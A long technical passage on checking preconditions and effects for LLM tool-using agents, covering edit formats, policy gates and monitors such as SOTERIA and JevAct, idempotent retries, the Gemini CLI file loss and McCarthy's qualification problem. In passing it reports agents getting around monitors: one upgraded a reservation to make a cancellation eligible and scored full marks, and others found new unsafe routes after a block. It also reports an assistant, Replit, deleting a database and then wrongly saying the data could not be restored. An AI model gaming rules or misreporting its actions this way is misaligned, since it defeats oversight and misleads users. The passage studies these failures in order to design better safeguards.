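Althoubi measured the difference with 640 edits to 224 Python files. For each edit, he first constructed the correct final file, then expressed the edit in several formats and changed the original file, for example by adding lines above the target or changing its indentation. The last two columns cover the changes that applied to each format:

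| How the edit identifies its target | Correct, file unchanged | Correct, file changed | Silent failure, file changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quoted text | 100% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted text, ignoring spacing | 100% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Closest match to quoted text | 100% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff, which quotes the surrounding lines | 100% | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |

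After the lines in a file shifted by just one, edits that used line numbers corrupted 99.1% of the files without raising an error. The number of files corrupted in practice therefore depends on how often lines shift. An agent can cause a shift by itself when it inserts a line near the top of a file, which moves everything below and makes any line numbers it noted earlier for those lines wrong.

An edit that identifies the function to replace by name can change the wrong one, because some files contain several functions with the same name. This happened in 12.7% of such edits, even though the file had not changed.

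Quoted text can also appear in more than one place, and an editing tool that uses the first match will sometimes change the wrong one. This happened in about 2% of Althoubi's trials with exact quotes, and in 11 of 97 edits in *Copy-as-Decode* (2026), which compared edit formats on code and prose. The zeros in the table hold only if the tool refuses to act when it finds more than one match.

Current coding agents have adopted much of this. According to Anthropic's documentation, the edit tool in its coding agent, Claude Code, requires the quoted text to match exactly and to occur only once, unless the model asks to replace every occurrence. If the file has changed since the model read it, the tool can still make the edit if the quoted text matches, and it tells the model that other parts of the file are different. This avoids the needless conflicts that a version number for the whole file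 would cause. But the match covers only the quoted lines, so if a colleague has changed the limit's unit from pounds to cents elsewhere in the file, `limit = 100` still matches even though the edit is now wrong.

The example in OpenAI's *Apply Patch* guide also quotes the lines to be changed and contains no line numbers. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a mixed format, where each edit gives a line number and at least one existing line to delete. In early experiments, requiring the existing line made the model less likely to give a line number that was off by one. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) reports that models often get line numbers wrong even when the file hasn't changed and every line of the source is numbered.

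The drawback of quoting is that the model has to reproduce the old text perfectly, including every space. Can Bölük (2026), in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, proposes replacing the quote with a short tag. When the model reads a file, each line comes with its number and a tag of two or three characters that a program computes from the line's content. To edit line 2, the model might refer to `2:f1`, where `f1` is the tag. If line 2 has changed since the model read it, its tag will almost certainly be different and the tool will reject the edit. With two-character tags like those in his examples, a changed line would keep its old tag by chance about once in 256 times. For most of the 16 models he tested, tags did as well as quoted text or better.

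The same approach would have helped Gupta. On Linux, a slash at the end of the destination, as in `mv report.txt NEW/`, makes the command fail if NEW is not a folder, instead of renaming the file.

### When a check cannot decide

Every checker meets conditions that it can't settle, and the right response depends on what happens if it guesses wrong.

| Checker | Condition is false | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
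| StateMirror | Warn, and block if the condition is necessary | Let the action run |
| Althoubi's command verifier | Block for syntax or a missing program, warn for an option | Let the command run |
| Althoubi's edit tool, Robust-Apply | Refuse | Refuse |

StateMirror omits any predicate whose details it cannot work out from the text, and it treats a condition as met if a probe gives no clear answer. STRIPS, by contrast, applied an action only if it could prove the precondition. The lenient rule is reasonable for a coding agent, because running a script that doesn't exist does no harm and produces a clear error, while requiring proof of every condition would stop the agent constantly.

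Althoubi's command verifier also lets a command through if it cannot extract any options from the program's help text. The improved version ignores options with several letters after a single dash, such as `-rn`, because these could be one option or several combined. This cut false alarms from 10% to 7%. The test showed no drop in the mistakes caught, but it could not have shown one, because none of the deliberate mistakes involved options of this type.

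A misplaced edit is more dangerous than a mistyped command because it can go unnoticed, so Robust-Apply uses strict matching rules. It first looks for a unique exact match to the quoted text, then for a unique match ignoring spacing. If both fail, it accepts an approximate match only if the similarity is at least 0.90 and the next-best candidate scores at least 0.20 lower. It also rejects any quotation shorter than two lines. In 8,320 trials, it made one silent error.

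On files that had changed, Robust-Apply completed 51% of the single edits, compared with 98% for a tool that always took the closest match. After each refusal, the agent has to read the file again. The looser tool may be acceptable if good tests will run afterwards, but its error rate rises quickly with the size of the edit. When an edit changed two or more separate places, the looser tool made the edit incorrectly without warning in 39% of cases.

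### Valid actions with the wrong target

These programs all check whether an action can work as written. Althoubi states that the verifier has no access to the model's intent and does not judge whether a change is correct. StateMirror has the same limit. If an agent tries to delete `report_final.txt` when the user meant `report_draft.txt`, the file exists, the command is valid and every probe succeeds.

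More precise references help with part of this problem. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) proposes running a tool call only after the agent has matched each thing the call acts on, such as an email recipient or a calendar event, to a specific identifier. This stops an agent from writing to "Alex" before it has worked out which Alex the user means. The agent can still choose the wrong Alex, though, because that person's identifier is also valid.

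In the archive example, a share link needs only a folder called ARCHIVE. If that folder is years old and also contains salary records, the command to share it still passes the check, because it is well formed and its target exists. The deletion that Fortune reported would also have passed, because the production system existed. To stop either action, a checker would need information about who may see the salary records or which system the owner could do without. Neither the command nor the files that a probe can read contain that information.

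## Checks before and after a tool call

A bank's staff know that an agent should not change an account until the customer has proved their identity, but the command itself doesn't show whether the customer has done so. The staff can write this rule down and have a program enforce it. Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of doing this in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* and found that the result depends on where the program makes the check.

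### Two gates for one rule

Lim and colleagues' agents handled 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, with a language model playing the customer. The agent had to apply the bank's written policies and use tools that submit transactions, apply for credit cards or change email addresses. Before using any of these write tools, it had to verify the customer's identity and record this with a tool called log_verification. The researchers counted a write as unauthorised if it came before a successful log_verification call.

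One agent used a state machine, a program that divided the conversation into phases: greeting, triage, verification, planning, execution and confirmation. In each phase, the model received a short instruction and a limited set of tools. If the program reached the execution phase with no recorded verification, it returned to the verification phase.

A second agent had no phases, and the model could choose any tool at any time. A program intercepted every write call and checked for a recorded verification. If it found none, it blocked the call before it reached the bank's database and sent the agent a request to verify the customer first.

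The model DeepSeek-v4-Pro, with the relevant policy documents in its prompt, produced these results:

| Agent | Tasks with an unauthorised write | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added check | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.009 |
| State machine | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.016 |
| Gate on the write tools | 0% | 49.0% | $0.022 |

None of the 467 writes that passed the gate came before verification. The state machine had the same rule but did no better than no check.

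The state machine failed because its check depended on the phase, which the program had to infer and sometimes got wrong. If the program treated a conversation as a request for information and the model issued a write anyway, it never checked whether the customer had been through verification. Every write has to pass through the gate, so the program doesn't need to infer the phase. STRIPS likewise attached each precondition to an action rather than to a stage of the plan.

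With the state machine, the model also solved fewer than half as many tasks. Lim and colleagues identify more mistakes in its write calls as one direct cause. The share of these calls with correct arguments fell from 72% without the state machine to 53% with it. The cost rose because the restricted tools and repeated retries led to extra calls.

The zero is expected, because a gate that blocks every unverified write can only let one through if it has a bug. It is more informative that the agent still solved as many tasks as before. But DeepSeek-v4-Pro had broken the rule in only four of 93 tasks to begin with. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unauthorised write in 41.7% of tasks. Written instructions cut this to 15.6% and the state machine to 11.7%, but the share of tasks solved also fell, from 25.0% to 15.6% with the instructions and 5.3% with the state machine. Lim and colleagues did not try the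 gate on Haiku, so we don't know how well a model that needs stopping so often would recover.

Such rates also depend on which model simulates the customer. Qwen3.5-Flash made unauthorised writes in 32.0% of tasks with one simulator and 10.4% with another, probably because the weaker simulator was worse at going through the verification exchange.

The gate checks for a record that the agent itself creates, as a proxy for the customer's real identity. If the agent accepts a wrong answer to a security question and the logging tool does not catch the mistake, the gate will let an impostor through. The rule, as Lim and colleagues state it, also does not require the verification and the write to concern the same customer. This was harmless in tests with one customer per conversation, but an agent that handles several accounts would need a stricter rule. Their list of write tools also includes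 the transfer to a human, so a customer who fails verification could not reach a member of staff.

### Rules about earlier calls

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, write rules that do compare identifiers. Some of their rules are contracts for a single tool. A payment tool, for instance, may have the precondition that the amount is positive and the payment method valid, and the postcondition that it returns a confirmation number. Other rules concern the sequence of calls. This one requires an airline's agent to read a reservation before cancelling it:

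∀ c₁ : Cancel-Resv(x, reason). ∃ c₂ : Get-Resv(x′). c₂ ≺ c₁ ∧ x = x′

Every call c₁ that cancels a reservation x must follow a call c₂ that reads a reservation x′, where x and x′ are the same reservation. The symbol ≺ means "happened before". The bank's rule could take the same form, with customer numbers in place of reservation numbers.

The same notation covers several other conditions:

| Rule | What a program has to look at |
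|---|---|
| Before a cancellation, check that none of the flights has been flown | An earlier call for the same reservation, and whether it returned "true" |
| Take the refund amount from the reservation | Where the value in the refund call came from |
| After writing a file, read it back | A later call with the same file path |

A program called SpecMonitor enforces the rules during execution. It keeps a list of all calls with their arguments and results. When the agent proposes a call, SpecMonitor adds it to the list provisionally and tests the relevant rules. Suppose the agent has read reservation RES123 and now tries to cancel it. The list contains no check for flown flights, so SpecMonitor blocks the call and names the missing check. The agent runs that check, which returns "true", and SpecMonitor allows its second attempt to cancel.

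A STRIPS precondition describes the state of the world, whereas these rules describe what the agent has done. This makes the rules practical for language agents, because a program can always record every call the agent makes, but it rarely has a complete list of facts about something like an airline's database.

The weakness of relying on past calls is that they may not reflect the current state. The ordering rule accepts a lookup from an hour ago, even if someone has changed the reservation since. An agent can also create the evidence it needs. In one airline task, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation. It then cancelled without checking whether any flights had already been flown, and received full marks on the benchmark. SpecMonitor would have blocked the cancellation because that check was missing. But its eligibility rule accepts any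 earlier lookup that shows business class, so an agent could satisfy that rule by upgrading the reservation and looking it up again, unless another rule forbids this.

### What happens after a block

An agent also needs to know what to do when a monitor blocks its action. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study of customer-service tasks in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The survey cautions that this result comes from a single study and needs replication.

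Soteria has the agent first write a plan as a small program with branches, such as cancelling if the customer booked within the last 24 hours and refusing otherwise. Dafny, a program that proves properties of other programs, then checks that every path obeys the rules and that none leads to a dead end. This is a form of temporal projection that covers all the branches at once. In He and colleagues' example, the first plan looks up the reservation and its age but omits the check for flown flights, so Dafny rejects it before any tool runs. The planner gets up to eight attempts to repair a plan. During execution, the agent sees the remaining steps as a flowchart and can return to it after being blocked.

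He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models. Claude Opus 4.6 did best:

| Benchmark | Completed, no enforcement | Completed without breaking a rule, no enforcement | Completed with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64% | 52% | 88% |
| Retail | 54% | 47% | 90% |
| Toolathlon (files and terminal work) | 30% | 12% | 19% |

On the two customer-service benchmarks, the agent completed far more tasks with Soteria. On Toolathlon, it completed fewer tasks than with no enforcement, but it completed more without breaking a rule. Soteria also costs more when customers talk to the agent, because it makes a new plan at each turn. An airline task with Opus cost $0.80 instead of $0.32.

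The improvement is less certain with smaller models. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and a limit of three planning attempts. Soteria completed 50.8% of tasks on average, while AgentSpec, a simpler monitor, completed 48.0% without a violation. The confidence intervals overlap.

Soteria broke no rules in any test. As with the bank's gate, this follows from the design, since the formulas that SpecMonitor enforces also define what counts as a violation. The researchers corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. The result therefore applies only to the final 98 formulas, not to policies they leave out. A language model drafted the formulas, and people checked them against the policy clause by clause, which took a few hours per benchmark.

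In a separate test, Gemini 3 Flash completed 62% of airline tasks with a verified plan but no monitor, and only 38% without breaking a rule. With SpecMonitor added, it still completed 62%, with no violations. A verified plan alone could not prevent violations because the model did not always follow it.

Several other rule languages exist for agents. An AgentSpec rule consists of a trigger, a condition to test and a response, such as blocking the call. Agent-C can express rules about order and where data comes from. Agent Behavioral Contracts combines preconditions with invariants, which are conditions that must hold throughout. He and colleagues translated their own formulas for AgentSpec, but between 7% and 54% of tasks still contained a violation, depending on the model and benchmark. Part of the reason may be that some rules require a later action, such as reading a file after writing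 it, and blocking a call cannot make the agent take that action. Soteria handles such rules by requiring the later step in the plan and checking for unmet obligations at the end of the task.

### Conditions that depend on the conversation

Some preconditions can't be checked against any tool's records. For example, an airline's agent should cancel a reservation only if the customer asked it to, not if the customer only asked what cancelling would cost. To check this, a language model or a person has to interpret the conversation.

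*Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, which divides the conditions by where the evidence is. Ordinary code checks what it can calculate from tool records, such as dates, amounts and counts. A model called Kev answers yes-or-no questions about the rest, for example whether the agent listed the details of the cancellation and the customer then said yes. Kev returns only a probability for each answer and generates no text, which keeps its cost below a fifth of a cent per airline task.

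Claude Opus 4.6 prepares all of this in advance from the airline's policy and the tool descriptions. It wrote 86 questions for six airline tools, along with the code and, for each tool, a logical formula that combines the answers. The formula is necessary because some conditions are alternatives. For example, a customer may cancel if the booking is less than a day old, if the airline cancelled the flight, or for one of two other reasons. The researchers then dropped 17 questions because Kev confidently reported a violation for more than a tenth of a tool's logged calls. They didn't check which calls were really wrong, so they may have dropped some questions about rules that agents often break.

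To be lenient in doubtful cases, JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if Kev gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. When JevAct flags a call, the agent gets an explanation and can revise, but after two revisions the next proposal runs unchecked. This limit prevents a mistaken judge from blocking an agent forever, but it also means JevAct can't guarantee that a call that violates a precondition will be stopped. The limit applies even to violations that the code has established from records, where a firm block like the bank's would make more sense.

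The results vary by domain. A task counts as solved here only if the agent succeeded in all three runs:

| Benchmark | Models that improved | Average change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | +3 points |
| Telecom support | 8 of 8 | +17 points |
| BFCL (function calls, no written policy) | 9 of 9 | +3 points |

The large telecom improvement probably has little to do with preconditions for writes. Agents often give up too early on telecom tasks, and JevAct has a separate check that looks for untried troubleshooting steps before the agent passes the customer to a human. The improvement also disappeared when a different model played the customer. On BFCL, the agents became more consistent but not more capable, since five of the nine solved fewer tasks when a task counted as solved if any of three runs succeeded.

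The airline benchmark is the best test of the division between code and judge. In a single run of 50 tasks with GPT-4.1, the agent solved 50% without JevAct and 72% with it. It solved 68% with the code alone and 57% with Kev's questions alone. Flagging every write once, whether or not anything was wrong with it, gave no improvement. Most of the benefit seems to come from the code, much as StateMirror's probes did better than model judges on facts about files. The four-point gap between the code alone and the full system is two tasks. With gpt-oss-120b, making the agent reconsider every write helped as much as the full set of checks, so the content of the warnings may not matter for every agent.

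JevAct would also miss some incorrect calls even with better judging, because its questions come from the airline's policy and not from the customer's request. Of 101 incorrect write calls in the researchers' development data, 42 failed none of the questions.

### When the reply is misleading

Every check described so far relies on knowing what earlier calls did. In the archive example, the share link needs a folder, which exists only if the first step worked. One step's effect is often the next step's precondition, so an agent that is wrong about that effect will also be wrong about whether the precondition holds.

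Soteria checks each tool's result against its postcondition and stops the run if the result doesn't satisfy it, for instance if a reservation's status is not "cancelled" after a cancellation. But this only tests what the tool reported. If the connection times out, Soteria passes the error to the agent, which can try again even though the first attempt may have worked.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, treat a tool's reply and its effect as separate things. They list four ways in which the two can come apart, shown here for the archive task:

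| Problem | Example | What the agent sees | What is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout after dispatch | The mail server sends the email, then the connection drops | An error | The finance team has the email |
| Delayed visibility | The agent looks for the new link in a copy of the data that is a few seconds old | No link | The link exists |
| Partial success | The server moves seven of ten reports | Often a success code | Three reports are still in CURRENT |
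| Conflict with another change | A colleague renamed the ARCHIVE folder after the agent last looked | A failed move | The agent's picture of the folders is out of date |

An agent that takes every reply literally would send the email again, create a second link, and email a link to an incomplete archive.

PLANEX, too, repeated an action when its effect had not appeared, and for Shakey this was usually harmless. If the robot was already at the door, driving there again changed nothing. Programmers call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Creating a folder is nearly idempotent, because a second attempt normally fails with a message that the folder exists. Sending an email or making a payment is not idempotent, because repeating it gives the recipient a second email or payment.

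### Verify before retrying

Mansoor and colleagues propose a program that sits between the agent and its tools and checks an action's effect before repeating it. The designer writes an effect check for each tool. It only reads the state, so it can run any number of times, and it has three possible results:

- **True:** the whole effect is present.
- **False:** the effect is absent.
- **Unknown:** the evidence doesn't settle the question.

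The third result is mainly for delayed visibility, when an effect may appear missing only because the data has not caught up. The check also has to cover the whole effect. For a tool that records an invoice, it must find a row whose invoice number and amount match the request, since a row may exist without an amount.

The program then works as follows:

1. Send the request.
2. If the reply is a clear success or a clear failure, report that to the agent.
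3. If the reply is ambiguous, as after a timeout, wait a little and run the effect check.
4. If the result is "true", report success. If it is "unknown", wait longer and look again. If it is "false", send the request again.
5. When no attempts are left, report failure.

Each request also carries an idempotency key, a code that identifies the intended action. A server that supports such keys stores the ones it has handled and does not repeat the action if it receives the same key again. Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the contents of the request and the approximate time. Including the time lets the agent deliberately repeat an action later, such as paying the same amount next month.

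An example with invented numbers shows what each part contributes. Suppose 100 requests to send an email time out, but the server has sent 80 of the emails. The effect check finds 72 of those 80 (90%) and wrongly reports the other 8 as absent. It correctly reports the 20 unsent emails as absent. Every retry succeeds.

| Response to the timeout | People who get two emails | People who get none |
|---|---|---|
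| Send again at once | 80 | 0 |
| Never send again | 0 | 20 |
| Check, and send again if the result is "false" | 8 | 0 |
| Send again with a key that the server supports | 0 | 0 |

If the server supports idempotency keys, even an immediate retry is safe after a timeout. Checking whether the call took effect matters most for the many tools that don't support them. The check can't be perfect for those tools, because an email still waiting in a queue looks the same as one that was never sent.

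Keys can also fail to catch a repeated call. If the program resends the stored request, the key stays the same. But if the language model decides to make the call again, it may word the email slightly differently, or the time period may have changed. Either change produces a new key, so the server treats the request as a new one.

### How much the check helped

Mansoor and colleagues tested their program on two simulated office tasks with a Gemini Flash-Lite model. In one, the agent had to create and activate a customer record and send a single welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. They introduced faults at three levels. At the highest, the chance of a timeout was 35%, of delayed visibility 25%, of partial success 15% and of a conflict 10%. Each figure below comes from 25 runs:

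| Task | Faults | Solved: plain retry | Solved: verify first | Runs with a duplicate effect: plain retry | Runs with a duplicate effect: verify first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
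| Invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The invoice task shows why testing only the final state is not enough. With plain retries and frequent faults, 96% of runs ended in a correct state, but 76% had written something twice.

The comparison somewhat favors the method because the prompt told the plain agent to retry without checking and to leave out the keys, making it more careless than an agent without such instructions might be. In the customer task, with only 25 runs per figure, the reductions in duplicates at low and medium fault levels fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. At the highest level, a fifth of the runs still contained a duplicate. Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that the check cannot help when it reads outdated information.

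In a separate test on the customer task, the agent still ran the check but could not retry. If the check did not find the effect, the agent reported a failure.

| Method | Solved | Runs with a duplicate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 58% | 42% |
| Check, never retry | 80% | 20% |
| Check, then retry if needed | 72% | 28% |

The check accounts for all of the improvement. The retry may have made the results worse, since each new attempt can introduce another error, though the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Still, when duplicating an action would be harmful, reporting the problem to a person may be better than trying again.

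As published, the procedure reports failure immediately after its last retry, without checking whether that retry worked, and also when the result is still "unknown". An agent that acts on this report may start the whole action again. A designer could avoid both problems by running the check once more after the last retry and reporting "unknown" as a separate result.

The second step of the procedure is riskier because it accepts any clear success without a check, and Mansoor and colleagues note that a call that only partly succeeds can still return a success code.

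### The folder that was never created

Gupta's lost files show why this matters. According to the AI Incident Database, he had asked Gemini CLI to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new subfolder. The assistant pointed out that it could not rename that folder and suggested creating a new one and moving the files there instead. The plan was reasonable, but the assistant failed to create the new folder.

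Gupta published his account on GitHub and, under the user name anuraag2601, linked to it in a post on the discussion site Hacker News, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. The discussion there quotes the assistant's explanation that the command to create the folder "likely failed silently" and that it had wrongly assumed the moves had succeeded. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers are still wary of AI coding assistants* also covers the loss and mentions that Gupta's original post is no longer on GitHub.

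Gemini's explanation is a guess made afterwards, and such guesses can be wrong. ITPro also describes how another coding assistant, Replit, deleted a user's database and then reported that the data could not be restored, but the user was able to restore it. So we can't tell from Gemini's message whether the command to create the folder returned an error that Gemini missed, or returned no error.

Mansoor and colleagues' procedure would have helped only if the command returned a clear error. Their program would then have reported a failure, and the harness could have held back the moves. If the reply looked like a success, the program would have accepted it and the moves would have gone ahead. Checking the disk for the folder after every attempt to create one, whatever the reply, covers both cases and takes a single read.

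Soteria similarly requires an agent to read back each file it writes. Agents often skip this step when it isn't enforced. Gemini 3 Flash finished one Toolathlon task in two calls, one to fetch some results and one to write them to a file, and never looked at the file before or after. But the rule only makes the agent read the file, and the model must still notice any errors in it. For a folder or a file of known contents, it is safer to have a program compare the result with what was expected.

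Looking for the folder checks both the effect of the first step and the precondition of the second. If anything might change between the two steps, the program should look again just before the move. No later precondition check follows the last step of a plan, so only a check of that step's effect can show, for example, that the email to the finance team never left the server.

In Gupta's case, a check after the first move could also have prevented the loss, because that move did not destroy anything. A program that looked for the first file in its new folder would have found neither the file nor the folder, and could have stopped while every file was still intact.

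## Preconditions that nobody has written down

A program can check for the missing folder in Gupta's case only if someone has specified that the folder matters. People leave unstated most of the conditions that everyday actions depend on, and an agent has to act anyway.

### The boat and the potato

*Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1977) introduced the qualification problem with an old puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two people. The puzzle doesn't cover how boats work, so a program needs a general rule that people who get into a boat on one bank and propel it to the other will then be on the other bank. This rule fails if the boat leaks or has no oars. Adding those exceptions isn't enough, because a critic can always demand another, such as McCarthy's example of a passing hawk dropping a cow turd onto the exhaust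 stack of a diesel boat.

McCarthy returned to the puzzle in 1980 in *Circumscription*, where he explained that even a rowing boat needs oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other. He imagined giving the puzzle to an inventive dunce, who suggested crossing by bridge, by helicopter or on a winged horse. When told the real solution, the dunce objected that the boat might leak, and then that a sea monster might swallow it. The puzzle doesn't rule these out, but people ignore them without effort. McCarthy wanted a program to do the same, and he thought it would be cheating to add a line to the puzzle saying that nothing can go wrong.

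The best-known example is a potato in a car's tailpipe, which stops the engine from starting. Ginsberg and Smith, in *Reasoning About Action II*, credit it to McCarthy, although his papers of 1977 and 1980 use boats. To start a car, a driver needs fuel, a connected battery, intact wiring and a clear tailpipe, and nobody checks all of these before every trip. Ginsberg and Smith separate three difficulties:

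- The program's vocabulary may be unable to express some of the conditions.
- People may be unable to write them all down, even with an adequate vocabulary.
- The program may not have time to check them all before each action.

The archive example already has the vocabulary problem. Its action model contains statements about folders, links and addresses, but none about who may read a file. Until someone adds such a statement, nobody can write the condition that the finance team may see everything in ARCHIVE.

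Even a full inspection would not guarantee that the preconditions still hold when the action starts. Thielscher (1996), in *Causality and the Qualification Problem*, asks how a driver who has just checked the tailpipe can be sure that it stays clear during the walk to the front door.

### Assuming that nothing is in the way

McCarthy addressed this by writing rules with an open-ended exception, such as "people can cross a river in a boat unless something prevents it." The program then assumes that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from its facts. McCarthy called this circumscription because it draws a line around the things known to have some property and assumes that nothing else has it.

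His rule for moving block x onto block y in situation s is:

∀z ¬prevents(z, move(x, y), s) → on(x, y, result(move(x, y), s))

If nothing prevents the move, x will be on y afterwards. Other rules list possible obstacles: one of the objects isn't a block, something is on top of one of them, or x is too heavy. To conclude that there are no obstacles, the program uses this formula:

A(Φ) ∧ ∀z(Φ(z) → P(z)) → ∀z(P(z) → Φ(z))

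P(z) means that z prevents the move, and A contains the program's facts about such obstacles. Φ is a guess at the complete list of obstacles. If Φ fits the facts in A and contains only real obstacles, the program may conclude that Φ contains all of them.

To show that the move will work, the program guesses that the list of obstacles is empty. An empty list contains no false obstacles, so the program only has to check whether the facts imply a real one, such as something on top of the block. If it has no information about the block's weight, it can likewise assume that its facts would show it if the block were too heavy.

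If the program learns that the block is too heavy, it has to withdraw its earlier conclusion that the move will work. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic because a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic.

STRIPS required proof that a precondition held, but circumscription lets a program act unless it has evidence that the precondition fails. Fichtner and colleagues' office robot did this when it assumed that no book was lost and no recipient was missing.

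In a puzzle, everyone accepts that there are no hidden bridges, but McCarthy regarded the same assumption about a real river as only a conjecture. A program might act on it at once, or it might first look for more facts that could change the plan. Boutilier's calculation offers a way to choose, but it requires a probability for every condition, and a designer can't assign one to a hazard nobody has thought of. McCarthy doubted that probabilities could replace the default assumption, because people settle on the normal reading of a situation before they consider sea monsters.

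### Exceptions to exceptions

Ginsberg and Smith found that lists of obstacles soon become unmanageable. Suppose a rule prevents a robot from moving block A to a place where block B is standing. If a rod joins the two blocks like a dumbbell, moving A also pushes B out of the way, so the rule needs an exception. If a third block stands behind B, B can't move, and the exception needs its own exception. In the worst case, the number of such rules grows exponentially with the complexity of the setting.

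They propose stating general facts about the world instead, such as that two objects can't be in the same place. The program first works out the result of an action while ignoring these facts, then checks whether the result contradicts any of them. One fact can replace many exceptions. For instance, the fact that an engine can't run with a blocked exhaust implies that a car with a potato in its tailpipe won't start.

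But the general fact doesn't determine whether the engine will fail to start or blow the potato out. Ginsberg and Smith note that a potato in the space shuttle's exhaust nozzle would surely not stop the shuttle. Someone therefore has to specify which facts can block each action. Some obstacles, such as a bookcase that is too heavy for the robot, don't follow from any general fact in the model.

A version of this method would suit the old ARCHIVE folder that contains salary records. Someone would state once that only the personnel department may read salary records, so nobody would have to think of salaries when describing the SHARE action. Before creating a link, a program would work out who could read which files once the link existed. The program would need a label or some other way to recognise a salary record. Unlike the facts about blocks, the salary rule describes what the company permits,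 so the link would still work if the program did not stop it.

### Blaming the right thing

Another difficulty arises when one action creates the obstacle to the next. Suppose someone puts a potato in the tailpipe and then tries to start the engine. The obvious prediction is that the potato goes in and the engine doesn't start. Thielscher points out that a program designed to assume as few abnormalities as possible could also predict that the potato is too heavy to lift, so it never gets into the tailpipe and the engine starts normally. Both predictions involve one abnormality, so minimizing abnormalities doesn't favor the sensible one.

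Thielscher, in *The Qualification Problem*, gives a similar example with a robot that can glue a block to a table. The program assumes as few abnormalities as possible so that the robot can act, but in some of the stories with the fewest abnormalities, something is already wrong with the block or the gripper. The program therefore can't conclude, before the robot has done anything, that the robot can glue or move the block.

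His solution adds causes to the program, which assumes that nothing is abnormal at the start and that an abnormality appears only if something causes it. The program therefore attributes the engine trouble to the potato in the tailpipe, but doesn't assume that the potato is heavy, since nothing has caused that. An agent needs the same reasoning when it changes a folder's permissions and later can't save a file there, because its own earlier change is a more likely explanation than a random disk fault.

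Thielscher also distinguishes actions that can't be carried out from actions that run without their usual effect. Gupta's file moves were the second kind, since the command ran but did something else. When a robot drops a block, Thielscher's program first treats the drop as an accident and tries again. If the robot drops the block again, the program infers that this block can't be carried. A rule like this would have stopped PLANEX from driving at the raised door sill forever.

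Some failures have no explanation in the program's vocabulary. Thielscher calls them miraculous and lets the program use that explanation only when no known abnormality fits. The program can then record that an action failed for unknown reasons, but only after the failure.

A standard theorem prover still has to rule out each listed abnormality to justify assuming that everything is normal, which is the computation that the assumption was meant to avoid. Thielscher leaves this problem open. Ginsberg and Smith set aside the conditions that a program's vocabulary can't express.

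### Which conditions can a program check?

Default reasoning lets an agent act without checking everything, but it would be wasteful to assume a fact that a program could look up in a millisecond. The preconditions of open-ended tasks fall into five groups, according to where the evidence is:

| Kind of condition | Example | Can a program check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that a probe can read | The destination folder exists | Yes, at the moment of the action |
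| A fact recorded only by proxy | The person in the chat owns the account | It can check the record, which may be wrong |
| A fact in someone's head | Which of two similar files the user meant | No, but the agent can ask |
| A judgment | A report is good enough to send out | Only against criteria that someone has agreed |
| A condition nobody thought of | Unknown until someone thinks of it | Not in advance |

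A readable fact can still go unchecked if no program extracts it from the command. This accounts for most of the false assumptions that StateMirror missed. When a check uses a record as a proxy, its strength depends on how that record was made. The bank's gate, for example, relied on a record that the agent itself had made.

An agent has more trouble finding out what the user wants. McCarthy's 1977 list of what a robot must take into account begins with tasks that involve other people, whose goals the robot may first have to discover. Dealing with a shop assistant is easier, because a customer doesn't need to know the assistant's wishes to predict that the assistant will hand over the goods for the stated price. An agent can deal with a mailing-list server in the same way, but it needs to know what the person who gave it the task wants.

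Asking someone may not settle a judgment the way it settles a wish. Two managers who both know everything about a report may disagree about whether it is ready. A program can check that the report has no empty sections and that its totals add up, and a language model can give an opinion on the rest, but neither makes the report final. In many organisations, a report becomes final when a particular person approves it, and a program can read the record of that approval.

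People can therefore move a condition from one group to another. A user's confirmation puts an intention on record, and a sign-off does the same for a judgment. After an accident, people often add an ordinary check for a condition nobody had thought of. But a sign-off is only a proxy for the judgment, and the person may have signed without reading.

### The archive task again

The kernels for the archive task mention only the reports' location, the folder, the link, the email and the team's address. The user is relying on much more:

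| Condition | Kind | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| ARCHIVE is a folder | Readable | Look just before the move |
| CURRENT contains every quarterly report | Readable, if someone has a list of them | Compare the folder with the list |
| The address reaches the finance team and nobody else | Proxy | Read the mailing list, which may be out of date |
| "Quarterly reports" includes the unaudited ones | In the user's head | Ask |
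| The reports are final | Judgment | Look for a sign-off, or ask the person responsible |
| The finance team may see everything else in ARCHIVE | Partly a proxy, partly a judgment | Read the access labels, and ask about files without one |
| Nothing else needs the reports to stay in CURRENT | Nobody thought of it | Nothing, until someone raises it |

The final row could be a script that reads CURRENT every Monday to draw a chart for the board. Moving the reports would break the script, even though every action succeeds and the goal is achieved. Like any example of an unforeseen condition, this one is no longer unforeseen once someone has described it. It is then easy to check, because a program can search the company's scripts for the folder's name.

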